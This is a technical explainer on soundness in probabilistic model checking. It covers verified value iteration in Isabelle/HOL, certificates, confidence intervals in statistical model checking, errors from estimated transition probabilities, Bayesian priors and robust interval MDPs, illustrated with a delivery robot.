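Kohlen and colleagues document two faults in methods that were meant to be sound. The first is the omission in the published pseudocode for sound value iteration. A programmer who followed the pseudocode and tested the result on the 77 benchmark models that the omission does not affect would have found nothing wrong. The second is in mcsta's implementation of interval iteration for expected rewards, which diverges on some inputs even though the algorithm is correct. A user is more likely to notice a computation that never converges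 than a plausible wrong number. Kohlen and colleagues do not link either fault to a failure in a deployed system.

### A solver with a machine-checked proof

Kohlen and colleagues aimed to rule out both kinds of fault by deriving a program from their Isabelle/HOL proof of interval iteration. Isabelle/HOL checks every inference in a small kernel, so a bug elsewhere in its software cannot make it accept a false theorem.

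They began with exact real numbers. In an MDP with merged end components, the number of updates that the two sequences need to come within a distance ε of each other is at most

I · ⌈log ε / log(1 − ηᴵ)⌉

where η is the smallest transition probability and I is the number of steps within which every policy has some chance of reaching a final state. For the slow chain with δ = 10⁻⁶, η is 5 × 10⁻⁷ and I is 1. Closing the gap to 2 × 10⁻⁶ therefore takes at most about 26 million updates, twice the 13.1 million it really needs. For larger models, the limit is usually far too pessimistic.

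They then turned the mathematics into a program by refinement, replacing one abstract element at a time and proving that each replacement preserved the bounds. Lists became arrays, and real numbers became floating-point numbers known to lie below or above the values they represent. This works only for non-negative numbers. For example, −2 is a lower bound for 1, but (−2) × (−2) = 4 is not a lower bound for 1 × 1. Probabilities are never negative, so the restriction doesn't affect this program. The final version is in LLVM, a low-level language that compilers translate into machine code.

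The resulting theorem guarantees that the LLVM program itself, given a well-formed, prepared MDP, returns valid lower and upper bounds on the reachability probability for every state. It does not guarantee that the bounds will be close together, because rounding can keep them apart. The program therefore limits the number of iterations. If it reaches that limit, the bounds are still valid but may be wide.

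Kohlen and colleagues compared their verified program with two unverified versions of interval iteration in mcsta, one with ordinary rounding and one with directed rounding. They used 49 benchmark problems with between a million and 100 million states, and required a gap of at most 10⁻⁶ between the lower and upper bounds. The verified program ran about as fast as the others, though the times cover only the iteration, since all three versions shared the rest of mcsta. It always reached the required gap but used on average 20 percent more memory than the version with ordinary rounding.

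The user still has to trust several things that the proof does not cover:

- The parser and the code that builds the MDP from the model file. If they produce a malformed MDP, the theorem no longer applies. If they produce a well-formed but wrong one, the bounds are correct for the wrong model.
- The code that merges end components. Kohlen and colleagues proved that the merging leaves the probabilities unchanged, but they had not yet built an efficient verified program that carries it out.
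- A small piece of code that converts mcsta's fractions into floating-point numbers. It converts the numerator and denominator first, then divides twice, rounding once down and once up. The first step can itself round integers above 2⁵³, and the published description does not say in which direction. Simple fractions such as 9/10 are unaffected.
- The compiler that turns LLVM into machine code, and the processor that runs it.

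### Certificates that a simple program can check

Model checkers are often too complex to verify in full, as Winkler and Katoen (2023) point out in *Certificates for Probabilistic Pushdown Automata via Optimistic Value Iteration*. An unverified solver can instead output a certificate, which is evidence that a much simpler program can check.

Wimmer and colleagues had already proposed this in 2008. In their six-state chain, two paths to the goal are enough to prove that the probability of reaching it exceeds ½. The paths have probabilities ½ and γ³, and a short exact calculation confirms the sum. But they knew of no efficient way to certify that a probability is at most some value.

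Chatterjee and colleagues provide certificates for both upper and lower bounds in any finite MDP. To certify an upper bound on a maximum probability, the solver supplies one number per state, and the checker confirms that an update raises none of them, which is the same test that optimistic value iteration applies to its guesses.

Lower bounds are harder to certify. In the earlier example of the two hopping states, the only way out is a gamble that succeeds with probability 0.4. If a faulty solver reports a probability of 1 for both states, an update changes neither value, so checking that no value falls would not detect the error.

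Chatterjee and colleagues therefore add a second number for each state, an upper limit on its distance from the target. Only actions that do not lower the claimed value on average count towards this distance, which must be finite for every state with a positive claimed probability. If the claim is 1, the gamble does not count, because it is worth only 0.4. That leaves only hopping between the two states, so each state's distance would have to be at least one more than the other's. No finite numbers satisfy this, and the checker rejects the claim. If the claim is 0.4, the gamble counts, the distances are 1 and 2, and the certificate passes.

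The team proved in Isabelle/HOL that valid certificates guarantee correct bounds, and generated a verified checker from the proof. They also extended Storm to produce certificates and used them to certify reference results in the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set. Developers use these reference results to judge whether other solvers are correct.

With certificates, developers can change the solver or call an outside library without redoing any proofs. Kohlen and colleagues mention two drawbacks. The checker has to read the whole MDP, which may limit its speed, and a simple check of the final bounds would need evidence that the end components were merged correctly. Chatterjee and colleagues avoid the second drawback by using distances, which let their checker work on the unmerged model. Their certificates also cover expected costs, whereas the verified solver handles only probabilities.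 One version counts the cost of runs that never reach the target, much like the stopped clock behind the robot's 17.27 seconds.

The verified solver always produces valid bounds, whereas a certificate can fail the check. A failed check protects the user from a wrong result but leaves them without an answer. Both approaches still depend on the software that builds the MDP.

### Confidence intervals from simulation

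Statistical model checking avoids building the full MDP. Once a policy is fixed, the tool simulates the resulting Markov chain k times, counts the successes, and reports an interval with a confidence level, usually 95 percent. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) calls such a procedure sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as claimed, whatever that value is. Sound intervals give a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, a bound that holds with a stated confidence over the random data.

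The textbook interval for a probability relies on the normal distribution. If a fraction p̂ of the runs succeed, the 95 percent interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/k)

The normal curve approximates the spread of p̂ well when both successes and failures are plentiful, but poorly when either is rare. If every run succeeds, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the probability were certainly 1. Several refinements achieve the stated confidence only on average over all possible probabilities, so they still fall short of it for some probabilities.

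A Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution instead. For confidence 1 − δ, its lower end is the success probability that gives a δ/2 chance of at least as many successes as were observed. Its upper end is the success probability that gives a δ/2 chance of at most that many. If there are no successes, the lower end is 0, and if there are no failures, the upper end is 1. If 729 of 1,000 simulated outings succeed, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.70 to 0.76.

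Many tools use the Okamoto bound, which is sound but requires more runs than necessary. It requires k ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) runs for an interval of p̂ ± ε with confidence 1 − δ. Estimating a probability to within 0.01 at 95 percent confidence takes 18,445 runs with the Okamoto bound and at most 9,701 with the Clopper-Pearson method, which is also sound. The normal formula takes 9,604 runs in its worst case, only about 1 percent fewer than Clopper-Pearson.

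A second problem arises when a tool checks the interval after every run and stops as soon as it is narrow enough. The width depends on the results so far, so the tool tends to stop when chance has made the interval misleadingly narrow. Even Clopper-Pearson intervals are unsound when recomputed in this way. Budde and colleagues recommend calculating the number of runs in advance, for the worst case of p̂ = ½.

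They surveyed the default methods of the available tools in late 2024. Of the eight tools that let the user fix the number of runs when estimating a probability, five used a sound method. Of the ten that let the user fix the precision, only two did. These are some of the defaults for probabilities:

| Tool | User fixes the number of runs | User fixes the precision |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM 4.8.1 | Student's t: unsound | Student's t after each run: unsound |
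| UPPAAL SMC 5.0.0 | Clopper-Pearson: sound | Clopper-Pearson after each run: unsound |
| COSMOS | Clopper-Pearson: sound | Normal interval after each run: unsound |
| Plasma Lab | Okamoto: sound | Okamoto: sound |
| SMC Storm | Not supported | Chen's method: no complete proof |

Student's t is a variant of the normal interval for small samples. Budde and colleagues added their recommended methods to their tool, MODES, which has used Clopper-Pearson by default since version 3.1.281. Other tools may also have changed since the survey.

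To see how much this matters in practice, the team tested expected rewards on 44 benchmark problems, computing 5,000 intervals per problem, each from 1,000 runs. Normal intervals with a nominal confidence level of 95 percent contained the true value 94.6 percent of the time on average, and 90.8 percent on the worst problem. When sampling stopped as soon as the interval was narrow enough, those figures fell to 93.7 and 72.3 percent. The shortfall is therefore usually small on ordinary models. However, the team resolved every choice in the MDPs at random, and a good policy may make failures much rarer than random choices do.

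### A rare event with a large cost

Suppose one outing in a thousand leaves a robot stuck for 1,000 minutes and the others cause no delay. The mean delay is 1 minute per outing. An engineer who does not know this simulates 500 outings.

The probability that none of the 500 simulated robots gets stuck is 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61. In that case, every loss is 0, so the normal interval shrinks to the single point 0 and misses the true mean. The interval contains the true mean if between one and four robots get stuck, and more than four is very unlikely. The 95 percent confidence interval therefore contains the true mean only about 39 percent of the time. Budde and colleagues measured the same figure on a chain with these numbers.

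For rewards, they recommend the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, or DKW, when the number of runs is fixed. It concerns the fraction of runs whose reward is at most x. With confidence 1 − δ, the observed fraction is within

χ = √(ln(2/δ)/(2k))

of the true probability for every x at once. If all rewards lie between a and b, this limits the mean. To get the lower bound, the tool replaces the largest rewards, a fraction χ of the sample, with a and takes the average. To get the upper bound, it replaces the smallest fraction χ with b. For 500 runs at 95 percent confidence, χ is about 0.061.

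If none of the 500 robots gets stuck, the methods give these results:

| Method | 95 percent interval for the mean loss | Contains the true mean? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 to 0 minutes | No |
| Clopper-Pearson for the chance of getting stuck, times 1,000 minutes | 0 to 7.4 minutes | Yes |
| DKW with losses between 0 and 1,000 minutes | 0 to 61 minutes | Yes |

Clopper-Pearson does better here because it uses the fact that only two losses are possible. DKW also works when there are many possible losses, but its bound must allow for up to 6 percent of outings losing the full 1,000 minutes.

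Narrowing the Clopper-Pearson interval to half a minute either side would typically take about 18,000 outings. Hoeffding's inequality extends the Okamoto bound to rewards and is the recommended method when the user fixes the precision, but it would need about 7.4 million outings for the same precision. DKW intervals are never wider than Hoeffding's and at best half as wide. In tests with 500,000 runs per problem, Hoeffding's intervals were on average about 1.7 times as wide as DKW intervals.

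Both inequalities need a highest possible reward b, and many models have none. If a robot can keep retrying a blocked doorway, any delay is possible, however unlikely. Simulation alone can't give an upper bound on the mean in such a model, because the sample might miss an extremely rare and extremely long delay. Budde and colleagues prove that for a finite Markov chain, limits on the number of states, the smallest transition probability and the largest reward per step are enough to give an upper bound. But the method is impractical. In an example with five states, it has to allow for runs of more than 500 million steps.

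For such models, MODES reports only a lower bound, which approaches the true mean as the number of runs grows. Across the test problems, each tenfold increase in runs cut the remaining gap by a factor of about 2.6. When the reward is the time a robot takes, though, an upper bound would be more useful, since an operator usually needs to know that the task will not take too long. Limiting the number of steps makes an upper bound possible, but that bound covers only the time spent within the limit.

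## Errors in transition probabilities estimated from data

An ordinary planner treats the transition probabilities in its model as exact. Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, calls this assumption prohibitive in practice, because the probabilities may be estimated from a finite number of samples and carry statistical error. Running more simulations narrows the interval around the model's own answer, but it can't correct a wrong probability in the model. How much the error affects the guarantee depends on the length of the task and on whether the data include every possible outcome.

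### From counts to an interval

Suppose a robot has visited a door 20 times and found it open 18 times. The usual estimate of p, the probability that the door is open, is the observed fraction, 0.9. The Clopper-Pearson method gives a 95 percent interval for p of about 0.68 to 0.99. If all three doors on the office robot's route share this estimate, perhaps because the designer measured one door and copied the number, the success probability is p³. Because p³ rises with p, its interval runs from 0.683³ ≈ 0.32 to 0.988³ ≈ 0.96, but the planner would still report only 0.9³ = 0.729.

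More visits help, but slowly:

| Visits (90 percent open) | 95 percent interval for one door | Success over three doors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.683–0.988 | 0.32–0.96 |
| 200 | 0.850–0.938 | 0.61–0.82 |
| 2,000 | 0.886–0.913 | 0.70–0.76 |
| 20,000 | 0.896–0.904 | 0.72–0.74 |

An operator who needs a success probability of at least 0.7 could not quite guarantee it with 2,000 visits, because the lower end of the range is 0.696 before rounding.

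The table's figures also depend on the visits being independent. If the robot checks a door 20 times in one afternoon and somebody closes it for a long meeting, many of those checks repeat the same information. The office planner also needs a separate probability for each time of day, so spreading 2,000 visits over ten working hours leaves 200 for each hour.

### Dividing the confidence between doors

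Suppose the robot has separate data for each of three doors, and each was open on 18 of 20 visits. A 95 percent interval can miss the true value 5 percent of the time, so if the data are independent, the chance that at least one of the three intervals misses can reach 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. To be 95 percent confident in all three at once, the designer needs a confidence level of 0.95^(1/3), about 98.3 percent, for each door. If the data might be dependent, the designer can instead allow each interval a third of the 5 percent error, which works under any dependence and gives nearly the same level. Each door's interval then runs from 0.635 to 0.993, and the product of the three probabilities from about 0.26 to 0.98.

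This interval is wider than the one for a shared estimate, even though three separate errors partly cancel. The standard error of the product is about 0.09 with separate data and 0.16 with a shared estimate. The interval does not reflect this cancellation because the method takes the worst value for every door at the same time. Pooling the visits into 54 out of 60 would give an interval of 0.50 to 0.89, provided the three doors have the same probability.

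*Formal Verification with Confidence Intervals to Establish Quality of Service Properties of Software Systems* (Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2015) automated this kind of calculation for Markov chains. Its tool, FACT, replaces the unknown probabilities with symbols and uses PRISM to derive a formula for the property. It then computes an interval for each unknown probability from logged counts and finds the smallest and largest values the formula can take within those intervals.

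Calinescu and colleagues' running example is a web application whose operator wants to know whether a cache answers at least 2 percent of requests without help from the web server or file server. Of 5,884 requests, 3,174 went to the cache, which answered 187 of them directly. Multiplying the probability that a request goes to the cache by the probability that the cache then answers it directly gives a point estimate of 3.2 percent. With the confidence split equally between the two probabilities, FACT's interval is 1.95 to 4.61 percent, which includes values below the required 2 percent. FACT then searches for a better split, widening the interval for one probability to narrow it for the one that matters more. After 85 rounds it found an interval of 2.08 to 4.49 percent, and Calinescu and colleagues concluded that the application meets the requirement.

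The example overstates the value of that search. The intervals printed for the two probabilities are more than twice as wide as the paper's formula gives. They match if the square root in the formula is multiplied by the square of the normal quantile, about 5, instead of the quantile itself, 2.24. With the formula as printed, the equal split already gives 2.6 to 3.8 percent. The proof also assumes a split fixed in advance, but FACT picks the one that looks best on the same data. With thousands of observations the effect is probably small, but the stated 95 percent confidence level doesn't account for it. Choosing the split on older data would avoid this problem.

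The operator does not need the model in this case. Of 5,884 requests, 187 ended in the desired way, and a direct interval for that fraction is 2.7 to 3.7 percent, regardless of the application's structure. A model is more useful when nobody has observed the outcome yet, as when a robot that already has data on the doors is given a new task.

### How errors add up over a run

A general bound exists for tasks with a time limit. Let P be the model's transition function and Q the real one. For each state and action, sum the absolute differences between P and Q over all next states, and let ε be the largest total. For a door that is open with probability 0.8 instead of 0.9, the sum is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

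Fix a policy, and let xₖ(s) and yₖ(s) be the probabilities of reaching the goal from s within k steps in the model and in reality. They agree for k = 0. For one more step from an undecided state, writing P(s′) and Q(s′) for the probabilities of moving to s′:

xₖ₊₁(s) − yₖ₊₁(s) = Σ P(s′) · (xₖ(s′) − yₖ(s′)) + Σ (P(s′) − Q(s′)) · yₖ(s′)

The first sum is an average of the earlier errors, so it can't exceed the largest of them. In the second, the differences in probability sum to zero, so the positive and negative differences each total at most ε/2 in absolute value. Since yₖ lies between 0 and 1, the second sum is also at most ε/2 in absolute value. Each step therefore adds at most ε/2 to the error, which is at most Hε/2 after H steps.

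Steps with exactly known outcomes add nothing to the bound. With three doors and ε = 0.2, the bound is 0.3, and the actual error is 0.729 − 0.512 = 0.217.

A slightly better bound comes from running the model and the real system side by side and matching their random outcomes wherever possible. They take the same step with probability at least 1 − ε/2, so they agree for all H steps with probability at least (1 − ε/2)^H, and the guarantee is off by at most 1 − (1 − ε/2)^H. For the doors, this bound is 0.271. It is exact if the designer assumes the doors are always open but they are actually open 90 percent of the time.

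Because both bounds hold for every policy, they also limit the loss in performance from planning with the wrong model. The policy that is best in the model performs at most Hε/2 worse in the real system than the model predicts, and at most Hε worse than the best policy for the real system.

This can require an enormous amount of data. To keep the error below 0.05 over 100 uncertain steps, ε must be at most 0.001, so an action with two outcomes needs a probability correct to within 0.0005. The Okamoto bound then requires about 7.4 million observations of each action at 95 percent confidence. The requirement is so strict because the bound on accumulated error allows for errors that push in the same direction at every step.

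In reinforcement learning, where a system learns its policy from rewards, the corresponding result is the simulation lemma. It applies to discounted reward, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ for some γ below 1. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the total is at most 1/(1 − γ), and the step-by-step derivation gives an error of at most γε / (2(1 − γ)²). For ε = 0.02 and γ = 0.999, this bound is 9,990, although the total cannot exceed 1,000. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) points out that the original lemma becomes vacuous in this way at the large discount factors common in the field, and proves a version that is as tight as possible. The side-by-side argument gives 909 in the same case, which is below the maximum but still of little use.

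### Outcomes with no time limit

Many guarantees concern what happens eventually, so H is infinite. Suppose a robot in the model stays in a safe state forever, giving it an eventual failure probability of 0, but the real robot fails with probability 10⁻⁶ at each step. Its chance of having failed is about 0.01 percent after 100 steps and 63 percent after a million, and it tends to 1. A smaller per-step probability only delays this. Merging a breakdown probability of 10⁻¹³ with zero had the same effect in the earlier example of PRISM's library, but here the error comes from the data.

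Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, uses a two-state chain of this kind to prove that an arbitrarily small error can move a probability from 0 to 1 when the model has the wrong support. He also proves that no such jump can occur when the support is right. If corresponding transition probabilities differ by a factor of at most 1 + r, the best achievable probability of reaching a goal differs by at most

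(1 + r)^(2|S|) − 1

where |S| is the number of states. The proof writes the probability as a ratio of two polynomials in the transition probabilities, each of degree at most |S| and without negative coefficients. Changing every transition probability by a factor of at most 1 + r changes each polynomial by a factor of at most (1 + r)^|S|, and the ratio by at most the square of that.

Relative error matters here. In the slow chain with δ = 10⁻⁶, goal and failure each have probability 5 × 10⁻⁷ per step. Moving 10⁻⁷ from goal to failure lowers the chance of reaching the goal from 0.5 to 0.4. Chatterjee converts absolute errors into relative ones by dividing by the smallest nonzero probability in one of the two models. The divisor must be the smallest nonzero probability across both models, because lowering a probability from 0.5 to 0.1 changes it by a factor of 5, while his formula gives 1.8.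 In practice, the conversion requires some knowledge of the smallest probabilities in the real system.

For the delivery model with 16,672 states, keeping the bound below 0.05 would require every probability to be correct to within about 1.5 parts in a million. Most maps tolerate much larger errors, but loops can greatly amplify them. Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a corridor with 201 positions and moves one position left or right with equal probability at each step. It reaches the right-hand end first with probability 0.5. If the true chance of moving right is 0.51, that probability rises to 0.98.

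Chatterjee argues that it is often realistic to assume the model has the right support, because engineers typically know which variables a step can change and lack only the probabilities. That seems reasonable for software, but for a robot that sometimes swerves around people and ends up at the wrong node, the list of possible outcomes may come from the log rather than from engineers' knowledge.

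### No failures in 300 trials

An outcome that has never occurred has an observed frequency of 0, and putting that 0 into the model deletes the transition. Suppose a robot has crossed a doorway 300 times without getting stuck. The largest failure probability p that is compatible with this at 95 percent confidence satisfies (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 percent per crossing. Over the next 100 crossings, the chance of at least one failure could then be as high as

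1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

The robot may well be much safer than this, but 300 failure-free trials aren't enough to show it. The robot would need almost 30,000 crossings without a failure to bring the limit for 100 crossings down to 1 percent.

Some methods justify leaving out unobserved outcomes by assuming a lower bound on nonzero transition probabilities. The algorithm in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (2015) takes this bound, p_min, as input. If p_min is 0.01, each possible outcome would appear at least once in 299 trials with probability at least 0.95, so its absence from those trials is a fair reason to leave it out. If p_min is 10⁻⁶, the same confidence requires about three million trials. The trials themselves can't establish p_min, because an outcome with a still smaller probability would probably have gone unobserved too.

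### PAC guarantees from the running system

An engineer can also estimate the guaranteed quantity by running the real system, without learning a model first. For Markov chains, *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) cuts runs off at a length T, chosen so that the cutoff changes the answer by at most ε. It samples as many runs as the Okamoto bound requires for a precision of ε, so the observed fraction of successes is within 2ε of the true probability with the stated confidence. For ε = 0.01 and 95 percent confidence, that again means 18,445 runs. At 17 seconds an outing, the office robot would need to drive for about 87 hours, and the result would hold for one task and one policy.

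The weak point is T, the length of each run. If a leak gives each step a 10⁻⁶ chance of failure, it takes about 4.6 million steps for 99 percent of runs to fail. Someone who doesn't suspect the leak has no reason to choose a T that large.

In an MDP, testing a policy gives only a lower bound on how well the best policy does. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) gives both upper and lower statistical bounds. Its algorithm samples runs, guided by the current bounds, and updates each action's bounds from the average over many sampled next states. It stores a fixed number of values per action and never estimates the transition probabilities. End components, which kept the upper sequence of interval iteration stuck at 1, do the same to the upper bounds here. The algorithm therefore treats a region as an end component if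 runs stay there long enough, because the region then probably has no exit. The time required again depends on how unlikely an exit could be.

PAC bounds also leave a small chance of a large error, because they don't limit how wrong the answer can be in the remaining 5 percent of cases. Brázdil and colleagues present the algorithm mainly as a proof that such two-sided bounds are possible. They also corrected mistakes in their earlier conference paper and found problems in the learning method it was based on. An error in such a proof could invalidate the stated confidence without any visible sign.

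### What the logs leave out

All these calculations assume that the data are a fair sample of what the system will do, but logs from a working robot often are not. The figures below are invented to show the size of the effect.

A robot collects data only where its policy sends it. Suppose drives through a corridor fail one time in ten, but by bad luck three of the first ten fail. The planner then switches to another route, and the robot never makes the drives that would correct the estimate. If the planner instead overestimates a corridor's reliability, it sends the robot there more often, so new data tends to reveal the error, but only after the planner has issued guarantees based on it.

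Estimation errors do more harm when a planner chooses the option with the best estimate. If ten routes all succeed with probability 0.9 and the robot has tried each 20 times, the best observed success rate will average about 0.986. A planner that picks this route and reports its observed rate will overstate the probability of success by almost nine percentage points on average. Confidence intervals that hold for all ten routes at once protect against this, because they also hold for whichever route the planner picks. This is a good reason to divide the allowed error probability among all ten intervals, even when the final policy uses only one route. Planners can also use the intervals to choose the policy that performs best under the worst-case probabilities they contain.

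The estimated probability also depends on what the log counts as an outcome. If a doorway skill makes up to three independent attempts, each with a 0.6 chance of success, it succeeds with probability 0.936. That is the right number for the skill when the log contains only final results. If a software update removes the retries, the right number becomes 0.6, but the old log doesn't contain the results of individual attempts that would show this.

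Human help is harder to detect, particularly if the log treats it as normal operation, as the earlier analysis in Lacerda and colleagues' slides did. Say a robot completes 950 of 1,000 drives alone, passers-by rescue it on 40, and 10 fail. If the log counts the rescued drives as ordinary successes, the estimated success rate is 0.99, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.98 to 0.995. In an empty building, where nobody can help, the rate is 0.95. For a task with 20 drives there, the model would predict a success probability of 0.82, but the true probability would be 0.36. More data of the same kind would narrow the interval around 0.99 without correcting the error.

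Serious failures can also disappear from the record when a robot is redesigned. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* that engineers normally redesign a robot after a catastrophic failure, which makes the failure data obsolete. The log of the current version is then free of catastrophic failures almost by definition. A robot that loses power may also stop recording before it can log the reason.

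### Starting from prior knowledge

Bayesian estimation combines the data with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the engineer believes beforehand. For an action with two outcomes, the usual prior is a Beta distribution, which one can describe by a best guess p₀ and the number n₀ of imaginary observations behind it. After k successes in n real trials, the new estimate is

(n₀ · p₀ + k) / (n₀ + n)

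An engineer with no opinion might choose p₀ = 0.5 and n₀ = 2. After 18 openings in 20 visits, the estimate for the door is 19/22 ≈ 0.864, and its cube is 0.64. A colleague who chooses p₀ = 0.95 and n₀ = 200 gets 208/220 ≈ 0.945 from the same data, and the cube is 0.85. Such priors also give a small positive probability to outcomes that haven't been observed, as long as someone has listed them in the model.

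Zhao and colleagues use a range of priors to show how much the estimate depends on the prior. They tested the method on a simulated underwater vehicle that searches for a valve panel and turns the valves. In 49 missions, the vehicle made 1,566 transitions from the search state at one of its two speeds, and 85 of them took it to the next stage. The prior guess for the probability of reaching the next stage ranged from 0.01 to 0.1, with a weight of 100 to 300 observations. The lowest and highest estimates are (300 × 0.01 + 85)/1,866 = 0.047 and (300 × 0.1 + 85)/1,866 = 0.062. The true value in the simulator was 0.05.

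For another transition, the range was 0.0014 to 0.0032, which excludes the true probability of 0.001. These ranges show how much the estimate depends on the choice of prior. They don't include the full sampling error, so they aren't confidence intervals. Propagating them through the model gave a probability between 0.857 and 0.961 of completing the next mission.

For catastrophic failures, which the data never contain, Zhao and colleagues ask the engineer for one number: the confidence θ that such a failure is impossible in a given state. Many priors agree with that number, and they take the one with the worst consequences. After n visits without a catastrophe, the expected failure probability per visit is at most

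(1 − θ) / (θ(n + 1)) · (n/(n + 1))ⁿ

With θ = 0.9 and 300 clean trials, this is about 0.00014, which limits the expected risk over the next 100 trials to 1.4 percent. With θ = 0.5, the limit is 12 percent. These limits apply to an average over beliefs, while the earlier 63 percent is a limit at 95 percent confidence, so they are not directly comparable. The 1.4 percent limit is low mostly because θ is high, and the value of θ did not come from the 300 trials.

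Gerasimou and Zhao (2026), in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*, argue that engineers find it hard to state priors for individual transitions but often know how whole missions turn out. Their tool, EPIK, works backward from mission results to transition probabilities. One of their examples is a fruit-picking robot that positions itself correctly with probability 0.9 and then tries to pick. The pick fails with probability x, and after a failed pick the robot starts again with probability y or else gives up. The model gives:

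success = 0.9(1 − x) / (1 − 0.9xy)

expected time = (2.8 + 2.7x) / (1 − 0.9xy)

Suppose an expert knows from 200 missions that the robot succeeds 80 percent of the time and takes 4.75 seconds on average. Solving the two equations for success rate and average time gives x ≈ 0.316 and y ≈ 0.811. Substituting these values into the formula for energy gives an expected 2.84 units per mission, although nobody has measured energy.

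EPIK does this with whole distributions. It represents the expert's 0.8 as a Beta distribution with the weight of 200 missions. An evolutionary search then proposes distributions for x and y, evaluates the formulas on samples from them, and measures how far the results diverge from the expert's description. If no proposal fits both the success rate and the time best, EPIK keeps a set of trade-offs between the two. The engineer can then choose the most pessimistic of these for the unmeasured quantity.

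Gerasimou and Zhao tested EPIK on this robot and on a currency-trading service, with one to three unknown probabilities and 30 runs for each variant. In a controlled test on the robot with one unknown, the average results were within 0.004 of the reference values. The fit was looser with more unknowns, with the total divergence of the example solutions rising from 0.08 with one to about 0.27 with two or three. Two genetic algorithms performed about equally well, and both clearly outperformed a third search method. When the expert's figures contradicted one another, the divergence stayed high and the search kept fluctuating. Gerasimou and Zhao recommend going back to the expert if either happens.

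The reference values came from solving the same model with the same expert figures, so the test shows that the search can invert the model, but not that the recovered probabilities match those of a real robot. Gerasimou and Zhao say that the results are sound only if the expert's figures are accurate and the model has the right structure.

Even accurate figures may not determine the probabilities. If the expert knows only the 80 percent success rate, x = 0.3 with y = 0.787 and x = 0.2 with y = 0.556 both fit perfectly. The first pair implies an energy use of 2.76 units and the second 2.31. EPIK can retain several such solutions but cannot determine which is right.

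EPIK's output is meant to serve as the prior for a Bayesian estimator, which then updates it with the robot's own data. The engineer has to keep the expert's evidence separate from that data. If the 200 missions behind the expert's figure are also in the log, the estimator counts them twice, and its estimates look more certain than the evidence supports. If operators freed the robot during some of those missions without reporting it, the expert's 80 percent figure already includes the effect of their help.

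## Planning against a set of possible models

An engineer can plan with an interval such as "between 0.68 and 0.99" instead of a single number by using a robust Markov decision process (robust MDP). A robust MDP replaces the single transition function with an uncertainty set, which contains every transition function the modeller considers possible. The planner looks for the policy with the best worst-case result over this set. That policy is guaranteed to do at least this well under every model in the set, and so on the real system if the set contains its true transition function.

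### The worst case of one action

The most common kind is the interval MDP. Each transition has a lower and an upper bound, and the set contains all transition functions that respect the bounds and whose probabilities sum to 1 for each action. Suilen and colleagues describe the problem as a game. The planner picks an action, and an imaginary opponent, conventionally called nature, picks the probabilities from the set to make the result as bad as possible. Value iteration needs one extra step to allow for this:

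xₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ min Σ P(s, a, s′) · xₖ(s′)

where the minimum ranges over the distributions P(s, a, ·) that the set allows for that action.

With interval bounds, the solver doesn't need general optimisation software. It assigns each outcome its lower bound, then distributes the remaining probability starting with the worst outcome, filling each to its upper bound before moving to the next.

On its morning drive from v3 to v4, the office robot reached v4 with probability 0.7, ended at v0 with probability 0.2 and got stuck with probability 0.1. In this example, those probabilities are uncertain within intervals, and the chance of completing the task afterward is 0.9 from v4, 0.5 from v0 and 0 when stuck. The intervals and completion probabilities are invented.

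| Outcome | Value | Interval | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | 0 | 0.05–0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| v0 | 0.5 | 0.10–0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| v4 | 0.9 | 0.60–0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The lower bounds add up to 0.75, which leaves 0.25 to assign. "Stuck" gets 0.15, which brings it to its upper bound. The remaining 0.10 goes to v0, and v4 stays at its lower bound. The worst-case value is 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64, compared with 0.73 for the original estimates. Assigning the 0.25 in the opposite order gives the best-case value, 0.795.

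In a model with loops, the solver repeats this step until the values settle. For example, a robot might try to get through a doorway once per second. Each try has a probability between 0.40 and 0.50 of succeeding and between 0.02 and 0.08 of leaving the robot stuck; otherwise, the robot tries again. The worst case for each try is 0.40 for success, 0.08 for getting stuck and 0.52 for another try. The updates give success probabilities of 0.40, 0.608, 0.716 and so on, converging to 0.40/0.48, or about 0.83. An ordinary planner using estimates of 0.45 for success and 0.05 for getting stuck would report 0.9.

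### What the robust value guarantees

Suppose the planner returns a policy whose lowest success probability over the models in the set is v. If the true transition function is in the set, the policy succeeds with probability at least v. This holds wherever the true probabilities lie within their intervals.

When the intervals are estimated from data, the guarantee holds only with the confidence that all the intervals simultaneously contain their true values. The lower limit of 0.26 calculated earlier for three separately measured doors is a robust value with 95 percent confidence.

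Joint confidence takes less extra data than one might expect. Going from one interval to a thousand raises the confidence required of each from 95 to 99.995 percent, but under the normal approximation this makes each interval only about twice as wide.

The robust policy can also differ from the ordinary one. Suppose a robot got through one corridor on 18 of 20 drives and another on 1,700 of 2,000. An ordinary planner chooses the first corridor because its observed success rate is higher, 0.90 compared with 0.85. A robust planner uses the lowest rate in each corridor's 95 percent interval, about 0.68 for the first and 0.83 for the second, so it chooses the second.

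### Intervals that begin at zero

An outcome that has never occurred gets a probability interval with a lower bound of 0. At least for goals with no time limit, standard robust value iteration requires every listed transition to have a lower bound above 0, so that all models in the set have the same support. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*, call this the constant-support assumption.

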